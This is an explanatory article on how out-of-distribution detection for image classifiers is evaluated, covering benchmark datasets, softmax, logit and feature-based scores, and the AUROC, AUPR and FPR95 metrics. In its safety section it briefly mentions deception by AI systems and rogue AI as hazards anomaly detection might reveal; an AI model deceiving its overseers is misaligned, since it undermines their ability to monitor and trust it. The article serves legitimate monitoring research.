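# Evaluation protocols for out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

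## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it tested?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a trained machine-learning model differs in kind from the model's training data. For image classifiers, the term usually has a narrower meaning. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as predicting whether a test image belongs to none of the predefined classes.

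An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, called classes. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. Developers train a CIFAR-10 classifier by adjusting its internal numbers on a training set of 50,000 labelled images until its outputs match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images not used in training. This procedure gives the classifier no way to reject an image, so it will assign one of the ten classes even to a photograph of a house number.

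A classifier often assigns a low probability to its answer when an image belongs to none of its classes, and much of the field relies on that tendency. But the probability can also be high. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier whose top-class probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number.

Part of the reason lies in the last step of the computation. For each class the classifier produces a raw number, a logit, and the softmax function turns the ten logits f_1 to f_10 into probabilities that add up to one:

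p_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_10)]

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all ten logits changes none of the probabilities. If the top logit exceeds each of the other nine by a gap g, the top probability is 1/(1 + 9·exp(−g)), which is 0.23 for a gap of 1, 0.69 for a gap of 3 and 0.99 for a gap of 6.8. A picture whose logits are all low can therefore still get a probability near one if one logit is far enough above the rest. Something like this happened with the house number. Its top logit works out at about 7.1 from Liu and colleagues' figures, against 11.2 for the CIFAR-10 picture, and softmax discarded that difference.

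### Scores and thresholds

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and classes as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) states the problem with two probability distributions over images, P and Q. The training images come from P. Test images come from a mixture of P and Q, and each has a hidden tag (0 for P, 1 for Q) that the detector must infer from the image alone.

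This leaves open how different Q has to be. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper behind a benchmark suite that many later studies use. Roughly, Q counts as OOD if nearly all of its probability is in regions where P has almost none. Their example is a photograph of a car, relative to a dataset of animals. To build the benchmark, however, they compare lists of classes instead of estimating densities, and treat images from public datasets as outliers if the classifier has no class for them.

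A detector sits on top of the classifier and computes a number for each image, the OOD score, where higher means more likely to be OOD. The score might be the negative of the top softmax probability, or the distance from the image to its nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The decision then takes two lines, with S(x) for the score of image x and λ for a threshold:

```
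flag x as OOD    if S(x) ≥ λ
accept x as ID   if S(x) < λ
```

If the detector accepts the image, the system uses the classifier's answer. If it flags the image, the system can pass it to a person or use a cautious default. Liang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use scores that are high for familiar images, so their inequalities are the reverse of those here.

It makes sense to set λ on ID data, since whoever deploys the system has plenty of it and does not know what outliers will turn up. Liu and colleagues choose a value that accepts a high fraction of ID images. With 1,000 ID images and a target of 95%, one sorts the scores and puts λ just above the 950th, so the detector wrongly flags the other 50 images as outliers. How many real outliers it catches depends on what they are, and has to be measured with a test.

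### The standard test

The usual test pairs one ID dataset with one OOD dataset. To test CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a collection of house-number images, OpenOOD v1.5 trains a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. It sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for choosing the detector's settings and uses the other 9,000 as the ID side of the test. Images from SVHN form the OOD side. The detector computes a score for every image on both sides, and the test measures how well the scores separate the two groups.

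The detector never has to say which digit a house number shows. The only answer key is the dataset that each image came from.

Liu and colleagues tested this pair, scoring each image by its negative top softmax probability. A random house number scored higher than a random CIFAR-10 image about 92% of the time (this figure is the AUROC, for which chance is 50%). But a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 48% of the house numbers, which the classifier would then have labeled as airplanes, trucks or other CIFAR-10 classes.

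A test needs both ID and OOD images. Zhang and colleagues state a formal objective for detectors, the open space risk, which is the share of OOD probability in everything the detector accepts. A detector could bring this risk close to zero by accepting only a handful of the most typical CIFAR-10 images, but it would be useless. Including ID test images shows that it wrongly rejects most of them.

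Researchers then repeat the test with several outlier datasets and average the results. They also report the classifier's ordinary accuracy, since some detection methods change the training and can reduce accuracy. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) followed this procedure in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* to compare four ways of training a classifier, with five training runs for each combination of method and dataset. Where they had two candidate scores, they chose between them using validation images and kept the test outliers for the final measurement.

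A result depends on both datasets and on which one is treated as ID, so little can be concluded from it about either dataset alone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested several pairs in both directions, again with the softmax score, so the same images were ID in one experiment and OOD in another. A CIFAR-10 classifier separated its own images from SVHN with an AUROC of 91.8%, while an SVHN classifier separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 with 98.0%. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC was 87.9%, and with the roles swapped it was 75.4%.

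Using the source dataset as the ground truth has a weakness. Datasets differ in cameras, cropping, resolution and file handling as well as in what they show, and a score that responds to any of these differences will do well. The problem gets worse when researchers fit the score on samples of the outliers. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared the same kinds of fitted scores on outlier datasets used in the fit and on datasets left out of it. Most of the gain measured in the usual check came from recognising the particular dataset. The exception was a detector with a single adjustable constant, set on a separate validation dataset.

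### The datasets that recur

In the 2016 paper that started this line of work, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against photographs of scenes and against random noise. They set MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against handwritten characters, printed characters, greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and noise. Since then a fairly small group of datasets has done most of the work:

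- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.
- SVHN consists of colour photographs of house numbers, 32 pixels square, in ten classes for the digits 0 to 9.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, also 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100 matches CIFAR-10 in size and format but has 100 classes, none of them shared, though some come close (it has pickup trucks where CIFAR-10 has trucks).
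- Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of the much larger ImageNet collection, reduced to 64 pixels square.
- LSUN is a dataset of scenes, whose test set has 10,000 images of ten kinds of place.
- Places365 has about 1.8 million training photographs of scenes in 365 classes.
- Textures contains close views of patterns and surfaces.
- iNaturalist contains photographs of living species.
- ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, and its 50,000 validation images usually serve as the ID side of a test.

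CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K mostly serve as ID data, and the scene, texture and species collections mostly serve as outliers. None of these datasets was made for testing OOD detection. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead looked for outliers inside ImageNet-1K, whose validation set includes mislabelled images that show none of its 1,000 classes. They collected 655 of these images, from 522 other classes, as a new OOD test set.

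### Two kinds of shift

Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, so that it belongs to no training class. Covariate shift is a change in how a known class looks, such as blur or a drawing style. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats semantic shift as the mainstream target, and Zhang and colleagues agree that a blurry dog is still a dog and should count as in-distribution. The choice is disputed, and the survey allows exceptions such as medical imaging, where a model may need to reject anything that departs from its training data.

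Most dataset pairs contain both shifts. House numbers belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes, and they also differ from its photographs in colour, framing and background, so a good result on this pair does not show which difference the score responded to. Testing CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 separates the two shifts better, because both datasets were drawn from the same larger collection of web images.

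### Neighbouring tasks

Several research areas with confusingly similar names deal with unfamiliar inputs. Open-set recognition is the closest to OOD detection. Both aim to classify images of known classes correctly and reject the rest, and they differ mainly in how researchers build the test. In open-set recognition, researchers divide a single dataset by class, such as by training on six of CIFAR-10's classes and holding back the other four as unknowns. Known and unknown images then share a source, so there are fewer accidental clues to tell them apart, but the problem becomes very small. Open-set researchers also discourage using extra training data, which OOD detection permits. Zhang and colleagues consider the two names a nuisance because researchers in each area develop and compare methods on their own benchmarks.

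Anomaly detection looks for departures from what is defined as normal, without needing to tell one normal class from another. For Yang and colleagues, the departure may be semantic, as when a detector trained on hotdogs receives a steak, or it may be in the surface of a familiar object, such as a defective part on an assembly line. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead separate anomaly detection from novelty detection by their training data, which may contain a few abnormal items in anomaly detection but is assumed to be clean in novelty detection. They treat novelty detection as open-set recognition with only one known class. Both surveys acknowledge that people use the terms interchangeably, so the term a paper uses does not reliably indicate what its experiment did. Outlier detection is easier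 to distinguish because, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) notes, the detector has access to all the observations from the start, with no separate training stage before new images are tested.

Misclassification detection aims to catch a classifier's errors on images from its own classes, such as a cat labeled as a dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated this alongside OOD detection in one paper and used the same softmax score for both, but the two tasks can conflict. A score that is high for a confusing cat helps catch the error, but in an OOD test it is a false alarm because the cat is in-distribution.

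An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier fail, often so slightly that a person would not notice. The image generally still shows a known class, and the attacker can adapt to the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel left this problem for separate work, and the standard OOD test has no attacker.

### Why this counted as safety research

Hendrycks and Gimpel motivated their tests by observing that classifiers often fail silently, giving confident predictions that are badly wrong. Their hypothetical example is a medical model that confidently diagnoses difficult cases it should refer to a person. For this concern they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Amodei and colleagues with a section on systems that meet data unlike their training data. According to the agenda, a system in that situation should often still perform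 well, and it should detect when it is performing badly. OOD detection is an attempt at the second goal. The agenda also notes that a safety check that relies on a trained model can itself fail without warning on unfamiliar data.

Later research agendas made broader claims. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) discusses brittleness in the face of "unknown unknowns" and lists anomaly detection, which includes OOD detection, among the tools for monitoring AI systems. It adds that false alarms must be rare enough for operators to keep paying attention. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes deception by AI systems and rogue AI among the hazards that anomaly detection might reveal.

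An unknown unknown is an input that nobody thought to include in the test. Dataset pairs such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers are weak evidence of how a detector handles such inputs, because a researcher chose the outliers. At best, the outliers are new to the classifier and the detector, which requires keeping them out of training and tuning. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich made this requirement explicit in 2018, and several earlier papers had not met it.

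## How does the maximum softmax probability baseline work?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the softmax probabilities p_1 to p_K that a classifier gives its K classes. The baseline detector uses its negative as the OOD score:

S(x) = −MSP(x) = −max_i p_i

If a classifier with three classes outputs the logits (4, 1, 0) for an image, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3, so the MSP is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. For a second image with logits of (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, and the MSP is 0.67. A detector that flags anything with an MSP of 0.8 or less would accept the first image and flag the second. The classifier already computes these numbers, so the detector adds almost no computation. Its only setting is the threshold.

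### Why a bad probability can be a good score

Taken literally, an MSP of 0.94 means a 94% chance that the predicted label is right, but neural networks are often much less accurate than their MSPs imply. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average MSP was 91%, although the noise contained no digits.

However, detection depends only on the order of the scores. If nearly every real digit had an MSP above 0.99 and nearly every noise image had one around 0.91, a threshold of 0.95 would separate them almost perfectly, even though 0.91 is far too high as a probability. The actual scores overlapped more, but the AUROC was still 90%. A CIFAR-100 classifier had an average MSP of only 56% on photographs of scenes, yet its AUROC was about the same, at 91%. So the average confidence on outliers indicates little about how well the detector works.

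This still leaves the question of why outliers should get lower probabilities at all, since nothing in ordinary training asks for it. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, trace the tendency to the last layer of the network. This layer receives a list of numbers, called features or activations, that summarise the image. It computes each logit by multiplying the features by that class's weights and adding up the results. Leaving out a small constant, the logit for class i is

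f_i = |w_i| · |z| · cos θ_i

where z is the feature vector, w_i is the weight vector for the class, and θ_i is the angle between them. Training images of a class have long feature vectors that point roughly along that class's weights. The network has learned to respond to whatever distinguishes its own classes, and an unfamiliar image usually has less of it, or has it in odd combinations. Its feature vector therefore tends to be shorter and to line up less well with any class. Halving the length of the feature vector turns the logits (4, 1, 0) into (2, 0.5, 0), and the MSP drops from 0.94 to 0.74.

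The baseline's performance also depends on how the last layer's weights are arranged. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit, used pictures of clothing as outliers, and fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but the AUROC was high only when the weight vectors pointed in evenly spread directions or when the network learned them. Learned weights come close to the even arrangement.

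None of this guarantees that an outlier will have a low MSP. An outlier can be far from all the training images in feature space and still be well within the region assigned to one class, where the softmax gives that class a high probability. Pearce and colleagues found that this was the less important cause of failure. More often, the features of outliers were mixed in with those of the training images, so no score computed from those features could tell them apart.

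### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel used networks that were ordinary for their time. Their digit classifier had three fully connected layers of 256 units and misclassified 1.7% of the MNIST test images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a wide residual network, with error rates of 5.0% and 20.7%. The table gives their results for images. SUN contains scene photographs, Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, and notMNIST contains letters in printed typefaces.

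| ID dataset | Outliers | AUROC | Mean MSP of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | greyscale CIFAR-10 | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | uniform noise | 99% | 83% |

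These results are good for a score that nobody designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but they are uneven. Printed letters were harder to detect than photographs of animals and vehicles, which makes sense because letters share strokes with digits. The CIFAR-100 classifier separated noise from its own images less well than it separated scenes from them, which is harder to explain.

The paper describes the ID test set in one place as all test images and in another as only the correctly classified ones. The reported proportions fit the second description better. ID images make up 49% of the CIFAR-10 test against Gaussian noise but only 43% of the CIFAR-100 test, and the CIFAR-100 classifier makes more mistakes. This matters for later comparisons because leaving out misclassified images, which are the ID images most likely to have a low MSP, improves the baseline's results.

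As well as the score, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the detection task, with outliers taken from other datasets, and chose AUROC and AUPR as its metrics. They ran the same experiments on text and speech. The weakest result was on text, where a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text separated it from weblogs with an AUROC of 61%. They asked later researchers to report the classifier's accuracy as well and to choose their own datasets and networks. Researchers should then compare a new detector with the softmax baseline on the same classifier, but they don't need to match the paper's exact figures.

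They also built an alternative to the baseline. They attached a decoder to the classifier, trained the pair to reconstruct the input, and froze most of the resulting network. Then they trained a small additional network to tell clean training examples from deliberately distorted ones. They say this "abnormality module" beats the baseline on some tasks but not all, though it did better in every comparison in the paper. It raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% on speech and from 93% to 100% on MNIST. The paper doesn't include this comparison for CIFAR photographs, so its only evidence of an improvement on images comes from MNIST, which is an easy dataset.

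### Scores from the raw logits

Early challengers included ODIN, which adjusts the softmax and the input image, and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures distances to class averages. A simpler idea is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit:

S(x) = −max_i f_i

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit as the score because the MSP has trouble with large sets of classes. ImageNet-1K, for example, has many classes that look alike. A clear photograph of a dog may split its probability between two similar breeds, and the resulting low MSP makes a familiar animal look out-of-distribution. The largest logit can stay high in such a case. With Places365 as the ID dataset, replacing the MSP with the largest logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are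 more distinct, the average rose from 90.08% to 90.22%.

The energy score uses all the logits. Liu and colleagues define it with a temperature T, which they set to 1 for detection:

E(x) = −T · log[exp(f_1/T) + … + exp(f_K/T)]

An image with higher energy is more likely to be OOD. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so energy is always close to the negative of the largest logit. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states that at T = 1, −E lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K. That range is 2.3 wide for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

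A few made-up images show where the scores part ways:

| Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 4 | −4.07 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 2 | −2.41 |
| (14, 11, 10) | 0.94 | 14 | −14.07 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.50 | 4 | −4.70 |

Adding 10 to each logit in the first row gives (14, 11, 10). The MSP stays the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the largest logit and the energy both shift by 10, which makes the image look much more familiar. In the last row, two classes tie, and the image is the most suspicious of the four by MSP. It is as familiar as the first image by largest logit and slightly more familiar by energy, because the second strong logit adds to the sum.

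Liu and colleagues explain the difference with the identity log MSP = E + max_i f_i, where E is the energy and the f_i are the logits. On familiar images the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so the two terms partly cancel and the MSP loses information. They also argue that energy follows the density of the training data, because training pushes down the energy of the correct class. This second argument is weaker, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit of an image shifts the energy by that amount but leaves the loss unchanged. The overall level of the logits is therefore a by-product of how networks learn, and only experiments can show whether it is lower for outliers.

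In CIFAR-10 experiments with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the MSP accepted 51% of outliers on average over six datasets, while energy accepted 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% with the MSP to 91.9% with energy, and it fell by about a point on images of house numbers. According to *TriScore* (2026), one problem is that some classes receive larger logits than others whatever the image shows, so it subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy. The logits worth using also seem to depend on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the largest logit with the next largest ones, and chooses how many to include separately for each model.

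### Scores from the features

Another approach is to ignore the logits and ask whether the image's features resemble those of any training images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, take the feature vector just before the last layer, scale it to length one, and measure its distance to every training image's vector, scaled in the same way. The OOD score is the distance to the k-th nearest:

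S(x) = ‖z/|z| − z_(k)‖

The nearest-neighbour score used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, so a single odd training image cannot make an outlier look in-distribution. The distance between two unit vectors at an angle θ is √(2 − 2cos θ), so the score depends only on direction and discards the length of the feature vector, which has a large effect on the logits. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29% of outliers, compared with 38% for energy and 58% for the MSP.

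Activation shaping changes the features and then lets the last layer compute new logits, usually for an energy score. *ReAct* (2021) caps every feature at a value c:

h_j → min(h_j, c)

The cap comes from ID data, for instance the value that 90% of ID activations stay below. It is used because outliers tend to produce abnormally high activations, according to *AdaSCALE* (2025). This need not contradict what Pearce and colleagues found, since a feature vector can be short overall and still have a few very high activations.

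ASH, which Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, works from the other end. It sets the smallest activations of each image to zero, often as many as 90% of them, and then treats the survivors in one of three ways:

- ASH-P leaves them alone.
- ASH-B replaces each with s₁/n, where s₁ is the sum of all activations before pruning and n is the number of survivors.
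- ASH-S multiplies each by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₂ is the sum after pruning.

For the features (6, 3, 1, 0), ReAct with a cap of 4 gives (4, 3, 1, 0). If ASH keeps the top half, ASH-P gives (6, 3, 0, 0) and ASH-B gives (5, 5, 0, 0). ASH-S multiplies the kept values by exp(10/9), about 3.04, which gives roughly (18.2, 9.1, 0, 0).

### Dependence on the network

ASH makes sense when small activations are unimportant. This is a fair assumption in a ResNet, the usual test network, because the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the smallest features are the ones that barely respond. Many newer architectures, such as vision transformers, have features that can be negative, and a strongly negative value may be important evidence. For example, given the features (6, 3, −4, −5), ASH-S would discard the −4 and −5. The features sum to zero before pruning, so the multiplier would be exp(0),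 or 1, and scaling would change nothing.

*CORE* (2026) describes ASH as dropping to near-chance AUROC on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports failures on both a transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. Negative features do not always make ASH fail, though. *DAVIS* (2026) includes CIFAR-10 tests of networks with four different activation functions. With ReLU, ASH-S accepted 22% of outliers, compared with 36% for plain energy. With tanh, which produces negative values freely, the figures were 23% and 26%, so ASH-S still worked but lost most of its advantage.

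Other scores depend less heavily on how the network is built and trained. The largest logit and the energy depend on the scale of the logits, which varies with the training recipe. The nearest-neighbour score relies on training images forming compact groups. When Sun and colleagues trained the network with a loss that encourages this, the share of outliers accepted fell from 29% to 11%. The MSP also varies with the activation function. In the *DAVIS* tests, it accepted 58% of outliers with ReLU and 47 to 49% with the other three functions. But it does not assume anything about the sign or scale of any particular feature.

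### Is the MSP hard to beat?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) baseline performs worse than later methods on some benchmarks. Djurisic and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on photographs of species, scenes and textures, and the average AUROC was 82.0% for MSP, 86.2% for energy, 93.0% for ReAct and 95.1% for ASH-S.

Most of that lead seems to depend on the choice of outliers. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) hand-picked outliers from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from, so that the new classes would closely resemble the old ones in style. The MSP had an average AUROC of 79.8% across 13 convolutional networks. The best of eight newer detectors beat it by less than a percentage point, and ASH-B was slightly worse.

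In the same study, the largest logit ranked the outliers almost exactly as the MSP did. Its AUROC for OOD detection was slightly higher because it ranked misclassified ID images as more familiar than the MSP did. This also makes it worse at detecting the classifier's mistakes, a task on which the MSP beat all eight alternatives.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. They tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet with different recipes. When the ID images included only those the classifier got right, the MSP had an average AUROC of 90.7%, slightly better than the nearest-neighbour score's 89.1%. With only misclassified ID images, the MSP fell to 67.7%, while the nearest-neighbour score was 84.0%. How the MSP compares with other detectors therefore depends heavily on whether the test includes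 the classifier's errors, which the 2016 experiments appear to have left out.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, offer a more basic reason why newer scores struggle to outperform the MSP. They call the MSP "still highly competitive" but criticise what it measures. They argue that a low MSP shows that the classifier is unsure which label to give, not that the image is out-of-distribution. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are in-distribution but leave the classifier uncertain, and logit-based scores separated them from true outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

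Methods based on feature distances have the same problem. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily because training had never required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537. They also trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features, which no real detector could do, but even this classifier could not fully separate the harder outliers. They treat its result as an upper bound for every feature-based method. Since the logits are computed from the same features, the MSP and competing methods have much the same limit.

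The MSP ranked low on average across Krumpl and colleagues' 56 classifiers, while SCALE, a relative of ASH, ranked first. But SCALE, ASH and ReAct had their best or nearly best results on the classifier with the original training recipe, the kind researchers usually use to develop such methods, and their results varied widely on the others. The particular pairing of detector and classifier explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the detector or the classifier alone. A large lead over the MSP on one network is therefore weak evidence that the lead will hold on another.

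## What do AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 measure?

An OOD detection test produces two lists of scores, one for ID images and one for outliers. Nearly every paper condenses the two lists into the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Most add the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95), and many also give the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). A test with eight images is small enough to compute all of them by hand. Suppose the scores are as follows, where higher means more likely to be OOD:

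- ID images: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4
- OOD images: 0.25, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7

One outlier has a lower score than two of the ID images, so no threshold separates the groups perfectly.

### True and false positives

These metrics call one group "positive", meaning the group that the detector is supposed to find. If OOD is positive, a true positive (TP) is an outlier that the detector flags and a false negative (FN) is an outlier that it accepts. A false positive (FP) is an ID image that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is an ID image that it accepts. Three ratios follow:

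TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of outliers that the detector catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID images that set off a false alarm. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are outliers. Lowering the threshold catches more outliers at the price of more false alarms:

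| Flag scores of at least | Outliers flagged | ID images flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 75% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel rejected plain accuracy because it can be misleading when one group is much larger than the other. If 1% of images are outliers, a detector that accepts every image as in-distribution is 99% accurate.

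### AUROC

The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) gives the usual way to compute the area under it, which adds up one thin trapezoid for each step between neighbouring thresholds:

AUROC = Σ_t (FPR_t − FPR_(t−1)) · (TPR_t + TPR_(t−1)) / 2

In the example, the curve's height is 75% for FPRs from 0 to 50% and 100% after that. The area under it is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1, or 87.5%.

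Counting pairs gives the same AUROC. Four outliers and four ID images make 16 pairs. The outlier at 0.25 scores higher than two ID images, and each of the other three outliers scores higher than all four, so the outlier scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, or 87.5%. In general, AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, plus half the probability of a tie.

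The AUROC therefore doesn't depend on which group is treated as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every comparison unchanged. The ratio of ID images to outliers doesn't affect the AUROC either. If the test contained five copies of every ID image, the share of pairs ranked correctly would stay the same. And since only the order of the scores counts, squaring all eight scores in the example would leave the AUROC at 87.5%.

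Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale for AUROC, which they called debatable, with 90% and above as excellent, 80 to 90% as good and 50 to 60% as a fail. Any such scale is limited because an AUROC does not determine how many false alarms a detector will raise at the threshold in use.

### AUPR

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. With OOD as positive, precision in the example is 100% when the detector catches each of the first three outliers and 67% when it catches the fourth and last. Averaging these four values gives an AUPR of 92%. (Joining the points with straight lines, as some software does, gives 91%.) With ID as positive, the same scores give an AUPR of 89%. Papers call the OOD-positive version AUPR-Out and the ID-positive version AUPR-In.

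AUPR depends on the ratio of ID to OOD images in the test. If the test contained five copies of every ID image, catching the last outlier would bring 10 false alarms instead of 2. Precision at that point would drop from 67% to 29%, and AUPR-Out would fall from 92% to 82%, even though the detector is the same. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test, so chance level would also fall, from about one half to about one sixth.

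Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the chance level beside each AUPR for this reason. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had a higher AUROC on random noise (97%) than on scene photographs (95%), but its AUPR-Out was higher on the scenes (97%) than on the noise (95%). Chance AUPR-Out was also higher for the scenes, at 67% compared with 51% for the noise, because the scene test contained about twice as many outliers as ID images.

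AUPR's dependence on the mix of ID images and outliers can also be an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on an extra set of outliers, used one outlier for every five ID images in all their tests. They argue that AUPR is useful when outliers are infrequent because it takes their frequency into account. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% and the average AUPR-Out from 59.2% to 90.5%. AUPR-Out rose more partly because false alarms affect it more when most images are ID. The same detectors would have had different AUPRs with a different mix, so AUPRs from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same positive class and the same mix.

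### FPR95 has two meanings

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%. Unlike AUROC, it depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution images are the positive class, and researchers use both conventions.

Liang and colleagues, who introduced the ODIN detector in 2017, treat ID images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Liu and colleagues use this definition when they report that the softmax baseline accepted 48% of house numbers in their CIFAR-10 test. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the outlier exposure paper of 2018, treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers.

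For the eight images, reaching a TPR of 95% means correctly identifying all four positives, since three would give only 75%. The Python library probly also uses the FPR at the first threshold where the TPR reaches the target.

| Positive group | Threshold | Errors counted | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Just above 0.4, so that all four ID images pass | The outlier at 0.25 is accepted | 25% |
| OOD | At 0.25, so that all four outliers are caught | The ID images at 0.3 and 0.4 are flagged | 50% |

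Lower is better under both conventions, and a random detector gets about 95% under both, so readers can't tell from the number alone which one a paper used.

The gap can be much larger than in this example. In one of Liang and colleagues' baseline tests, with a CIFAR-100 classifier and Gaussian noise, the AUROC was 84.3%, but the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 99.2% of the noise, which is worse than flagging images at random. A likely explanation is that the noise images all had similar scores, and that more than 5% of the CIFAR-100 images had higher OOD scores than the noise. If every noise image had exactly the same score, an AUROC of 84.3% would mean that 84.3% of ID images scored lower than the noise and 15.7% scored higher. A threshold that accepted 95% of ID images would then accept all of the noise, so the FPR95 would be 100%. With OOD as positive, the FPR95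 would be only about 16%, because catching the noise would mean flagging only the ID images that scored higher.

The main benchmark suite, OpenOOD, has used both conventions. In the first version, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treated ID as positive and reported AUPR-In. Zhang and colleagues made OOD positive in version 1.5, citing machine-learning convention. But *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the ID-positive rate as the metric of the "conventional framework". An FPR95 or AUPR from the first version of OpenOOD therefore can't be compared with one from version 1.5, though the change does not affect AUROCs.

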